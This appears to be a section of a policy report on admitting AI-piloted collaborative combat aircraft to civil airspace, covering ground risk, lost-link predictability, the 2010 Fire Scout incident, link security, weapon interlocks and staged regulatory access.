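The route therefore matters more than moderate gains in reliability. The 150 CCA assumed earlier would each fly 200 hours a year. If they spent 5 percent of that time over towns with 1,000 people per square kilometre and the rest over nearly empty land, they would cause an expected 0.15 casualties a year, or one every six or seven years. The towns would account for 98 percent of that risk. Moving the flying done over towns to nearly empty land would reduce the risk more than making the aircraft ten times as reliable.

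A regulator can estimate the crash rate of a remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 from its long accident record, and the aircraft's pilot can steer it away from houses if it fails, as long as the link works. An AI pilot could do this without a link if it had a good map of where people are and its developers had tested it on engine failures. The AI pilot's crash rate is much less certain. After 1,000 hours without a crash, the 3/N rule still gives an upper limit 30 times the rate in the example. The regulator should use that limit in the formula, rather than the manufacturer's best estimate, and start again if an update changes how the aircraft flies.

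Replanning can also make the risk calculation wrong mid-flight. If mission software diverts the aircraft around a storm, from empty land to over a town, the risk per hour rises a thousandfold within minutes. Engineers should therefore set towns as areas the software must not fly over, and a run-time monitor should enforce those limits.

The formula gives only an average. One crash into a full stadium and many small accidents can produce the same expected number of casualties, but most people would consider the stadium crash worse. A regulator can deal with this separately by banning flights near large events.

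### Why controllers need to know what happens after a lost link

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by predicting where each one will be in several minutes. If an aircraft stops responding to instructions, controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way, so they need to know where it is going.

If a collaborative combat aircraft flying at 450 knots loses its link and the controller doesn't know what it will do next, it could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after two minutes, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. If the controller knows it will fly straight ahead, keeping other traffic three nautical miles away on each side means clearing a strip of about 90 square nautical miles. A Predator drone flying at 110 knots could reach an area of only about 42 square nautical miles in the same time, even if the controller didn't know its route.

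A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link and begins flying its stored route may transmit the code 7400. The controller's screen then shows "LLNK" or "LL", according to PointSixtyFive's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, a copy of FAA instructions. The controller looks up the procedure in the aircraft's approval and keeps other aircraft out of its way. Because procedures differ between aircraft, the FAA wants them available at the controller's desk in their simplest form, according to PointSixtyFive's *Beacon/ADS-B Systems*.

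Controllers also need time to respond to a lost link. After one study, FAA researchers suggested that controllers learn of the lost link within two minutes, and that the aircraft not turn for at least four minutes after controllers receive its route. In four minutes, a drone flying at 110 knots covers about 7 nautical miles, while a CCA at 450 knots covers 30, which could take it through several controllers' areas. In another FAA simulation, controllers rated lost-link procedures as effective when they were adapted from the published instrument procedures for flying near airports.

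Fern, Rorie and Shively's *UAS Contingency Management* tested whether a drone following known contingency procedures disrupts air traffic. Twelve retired controllers handled busy simulated traffic over Southern California that included one drone flying at 110 knots. In some runs the drone lost its control link and either turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes or kept to its planned route. In others it made an emergency landing or flew normally. The researchers expected sudden turns to disrupt traffic but found no significant effect on safety, workload or efficiency.

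This is encouraging evidence for predictable procedures, but with only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Aircraft came too close an average of 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after a minute, compared with 0.46 in the emergency landing. The controllers had also learned beforehand how drones generally behave after losing a link, and the drone's pilot told them about each emergency, so the result can't be extended to a jet that changes its route without warning.

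### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing 3,150 pounds (about 1,430 kilograms), was on a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). An onboard program should have brought it straight back to land, a Navy spokesman said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, but the helicopter flew northwest instead.

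An unmanned Navy helicopter flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. After some 20 minutes without contact, the operators regained control by switching to another ground station. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that the helicopter was then about 40 miles from the city and that the FAA knew it was a Navy aircraft and was monitoring it. Nobody reported a conflict with crewed traffic.

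The Navy found a "software anomaly" that let the Fire Scout helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that a user's action had also contributed. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and developed a software fix.

The fleet had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, but those hours tested the lost-link program only when a link failed. A regulator should therefore ask how many times the operators have cut the link, at which points in the flight, and what the aircraft did each time. The Fire Scout had no AI pilot, and it still failed to carry out a simple instruction to return to base. A CCA flying at 450 knots would have covered 150 nautical miles in those 20 minutes.

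### Can an aircraft that replans its route be predictable?

A fixed lost-link route is easy to predict because it does not change with conditions. Mission software could do better by routing the aircraft around a storm or to a nearer runway, but each such change makes its path harder for a controller to predict.

The simplest solution is to forbid replanning in civil airspace, except to avoid a collision. The aircraft would then be as predictable as an MQ-9, but it might fly into a storm it could have avoided.

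A better plan for a lost link is a short list of routes that controllers have seen beforehand. The aircraft flies route A, or route B if weather blocks route A. A transponder code or a short radio message could show which route it has chosen. This gives the software some freedom while leaving the controller only two paths to keep clear.

The aircraft could also announce a new route and wait before turning. If it used a separate radio for air traffic control, it could stay in contact with controllers after losing the link to its supervisor. The FAA researchers' four-minute wait would give a controller time to object or move other traffic. *Plan-and-Avoid* describes a more ambitious idea, in which aircraft coordinate their paths in real time. That would be useful between CCA, but a glider without a radio couldn't take part.

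Whatever method the regulator chooses, a monitor can keep the aircraft inside a corridor. The filter that Molnar and colleagues tested in simulation allows the boundaries to change during flight, so a controller might be able to move the corridor around bad weather. The filter would not help if the aircraft had miscalculated its position.

Developers can test predictability by repeating the same lost-link scenario many times with slightly different winds, positions and sensor readings. If a small change in the wind makes the aircraft pass a storm on the left instead of the right, an air traffic controller can't rely on its plan. A fixed menu of routes is the best choice for early flights because regulators can check every route on it.

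### Instructions from air traffic control

An MQ-9 pilot hears a controller's instruction, reads it back and carries it out. A CCA supervisor could also hear the instruction and read it back, but would then have to turn it into an order that the software accepts. A supervisor of four aircraft in two controllers' areas might also have to listen on two frequencies at once.

The aircraft could receive instructions directly. Speech recognition would save time, but if the software mistook "one one thousand" for "one zero thousand", the aircraft would fly 1,000 feet too low, which is the entire vertical gap between many flights. Text messages avoid that problem, and airliners already use them, mostly in cruise, where a short delay matters less.

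The software also needs a clear order of priority for conflicting instructions. In July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in Germany. The collision avoidance equipment on one signalled a climb, while a controller told the crew to descend. The crew followed the controller, but the other aircraft was also descending, and 71 people died in the collision. Crews must now follow the equipment when it conflicts with the controller, and a CCA should do the same. When no collision is imminent, the controller's instruction should take priority over the mission. Developers should check that the mission software does not return the aircraft to its old course as soon as it finishes a turn that a controller ordered.

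### Hijacked links and weapons on board

An attacker can jam an aircraft's control link or hijack it to send false orders. Remotely piloted aircraft protect their links with encryption and codes that prove who sent an order. A CCA needs the same protection in more places, because it may take orders from a ground station, a fighter or another aircraft, and its software may change often. An attacker who corrupts a software update doesn't have to break into the radio link. The FAA's radar order already requires manufacturers to assess security if their equipment connects to untrusted networks.

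An AI pilot could also make a hijacking less harmful. A person who takes over a remotely piloted aircraft may be able to steer it anywhere, but an AI-piloted aircraft could reject any order that would take it outside its corridor, even one sent with valid codes. This works only if nobody can change the corridor over the link that carries orders. A regulator should ask for tests in which independent specialists try to take control, including through a software update.

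Crewed fighters sometimes carry live missiles through civil airspace, and their pilots control the switches that arm them. For a CCA, the safest arrangement is a physical break in the release circuit that only ground crew can close, because no software fault or false order can then release a missile. Training flights can carry inert missiles, but an air defence patrol needs live ones, so its release circuit would have to stay off until the aircraft left civil airspace. The aircraft would need to confirm its position without relying on GPS alone.

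Weapons also affect the ground-risk calculation, because an explosion that tripled the lethal area would triple the expected casualties. Some CCA may carry jammers instead of missiles. A jammer left on could disrupt the navigation of distant airliners, so it should have the same kind of physical switch.

### Switching mission autonomy off in transit

A CCA could fly from its base to a training range under flight autonomy alone, with the mission software switched off, because the trip requires no tactics. It would follow a fixed route, much as an MQ-9 does. The regulator would not have to judge a learned controller or examine every change to the mission software. The Air Force buys flight autonomy and mission software separately, which should make this arrangement easier.

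However, switching off the mission software would not have prevented the YFQ-42A crash, because the fault was in the autopilot. It could also leave the CCA unable to avoid other aircraft, if the software that recognises them is part of mission autonomy. The detect-and-avoid function therefore has to run separately from the mission software and stay on throughout the flight.

The regulator also needs a precise definition of "off" for the mission software. If the software is still running and is only instructed not to steer, a fault could let it send commands. Blocking its commands physically or through a small, separately tested program is safer. Testers should make the mission software send extreme commands and confirm that the aircraft ignores them. They should also test the moment the software takes control at the edge of the range, since MQ-9s have crashed during changes of control.

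### Evidence the military wants to keep secret

A civil regulator needs to know how far away a CCA can detect a glider, but the military may want to withhold that figure because an enemy could use it to judge how well the aircraft's radar works. The military may also want to withhold the aircraft's lost-link logic, since an enemy who knew it could jam the control link and wait along the route the aircraft would then follow.

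The military can easily avoid revealing some of these secrets. The lost-link route for a domestic training flight need not resemble the one used in wartime, so the military can share it with controllers. It can also limit the radar to an ordinary civil standard in transit and show only that the radar meets that standard.

An independent laboratory could run the remaining tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for example, does classified research for the Pentagon, and simulations by Serres and colleagues, who worked there, supported the FAA's safety assessment. The FAA could choose the encounters, such as a glider approaching from below or two light aircraft at once, and the laboratory could test the CCA's secret software against them. The FAA would learn how many failures occurred and why, without seeing the tactics. A few staff with security clearances should still be able to examine the failures,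 because a pass rate alone can hide a weakness that affects only one kind of aircraft.

If the military won't allow even this, the regulator should keep the aircraft in closed airspace, because nobody outside the military can rely on a secret test, even if the test is excellent.

### Four stages of access

Regulators can extend access gradually, as the FAA has done with drones. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA required NASA's early drone flights to climb inside a restricted area and to have an escort aircraft when below 18,000 feet and outside closed airspace. It also required immediate notice of a lost link. Above 18,000 feet, in what the FAA calls Class A airspace, controllers manage all traffic. Later approvals replaced the escort with sensors. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Authorizes Northern Plains Test Site to Fly UAS* reports that large Predator drones could fly within 30 miles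 of an aviation park in North Dakota, monitored by ground radar.

| Stage | Who or what keeps other traffic safe | Evidence needed | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated corridor | The corridor is closed to others | Repeated lost-link tests, proof that the aircraft stays inside, and a ground-risk estimate | It leaves the corridor or departs from its lost-link route |
| Escort aircraft | A crewed aircraft's pilot watches for traffic | The above, plus tests of how quickly the CCA obeys the escort | It ignores or misinterprets an escort's order |
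| Transit under flight autonomy alone | Controllers, and the CCA's own detect and avoid | The above, plus encounter tests at jet speed and proof that mission software can't steer | It misses traffic, or mission software affects its path |
| Full integration | Controllers, detect and avoid, and limits on mission software | The above, plus tests of replanning and of controllers' instructions for each software version | It makes a manoeuvre nobody can explain, or flies with an unapproved update |

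A corridor suits a new aircraft because it requires the least trust in the software. The corridor doesn't protect people on the ground, so it should run over empty land or the sea.

Escorts suit CCA unusually well because these aircraft are meant to fly beside crewed fighters. An F-22 pilot could lead one to the range and watch for traffic for both aircraft. But the pilot also has to watch the CCA, and at jet speeds may see a small aircraft only seconds before reaching it. An escort is therefore useful as a temporary measure but offers weak protection against collisions with gliders.

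Transit under flight autonomy alone should be the aim for the next few years. It gives the military most of what it needs in peacetime, and the Guardian's thousands of flight hours are a precedent. On a sensible route, the CCA would climb inside a restricted area, cross in Class A airspace, where other aircraft report their positions, and descend inside another restricted area. Below 10,000 feet it could slow to speeds that the radar standard already covers.

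Full integration would let mission software revise its plan while the aircraft flies among airliners. Training flights rarely need this, and the evidence to support it would take the longest to collect. When the FAA published its 2023 guide for pilots, the *AIM*, even large remotely piloted aircraft had not reached full integration.

Regulators should write down the grounds for withdrawing access before the first flight, so that nobody can shape them to excuse an accident. Some should apply automatically. If an aircraft departs from its lost-link route, all aircraft with that software should return to closed airspace the same day, because they probably share the fault. A radio failure is not grounds for withdrawal if the aircraft then follows the correct route home, because the procedure worked. To regain access, the operator should explain the cause, correct it and repeat the tests whose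 results the fault has called into question.

### What refusal and closed airspace cost

Refusing access also carries risks. If CCA can't leave closed airspace, the Air Force has to base them beside training ranges or transport them there, and fighter pilots elsewhere will get less practice with them. The first crossing of busy airspace might then happen in an emergency, under the military's exemption from air traffic rules, with controllers who have never handled the aircraft. These risks are a good reason to allow a few carefully planned transits, but not full integration. Waiting would do little harm at first, because Edwards and Creech are already close to large ranges.

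Closing airspace shifts the burden to other users. Suppose a closure forces 30 airliners to fly an extra 20 nautical miles each at 450 knots. Each loses less than three minutes, but together they spend 80 extra minutes in the air. Light aircraft may be affected more, because they often can't climb over a closed area. Their pilots have to go round it or crowd into the space beside it, where they are more likely to come close to one another.

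AVweb reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority expects reserved airspace and temporary danger areas to become hard to maintain as commercial drone flights increase. The authority was describing civil drones, but military jets would compete for the same airspace and need longer corridors.

Shorter closures would disrupt other air traffic much less. A CCA at 450 knots crosses a 100-mile corridor in about 13 minutes, so if the whole corridor is closed for two hours, it is empty for almost 90 percent of that time. Controllers could instead close each part just before the aircraft arrives and reopen it afterwards. This would work only if the aircraft kept to its route and timetable, even after losing its control link.
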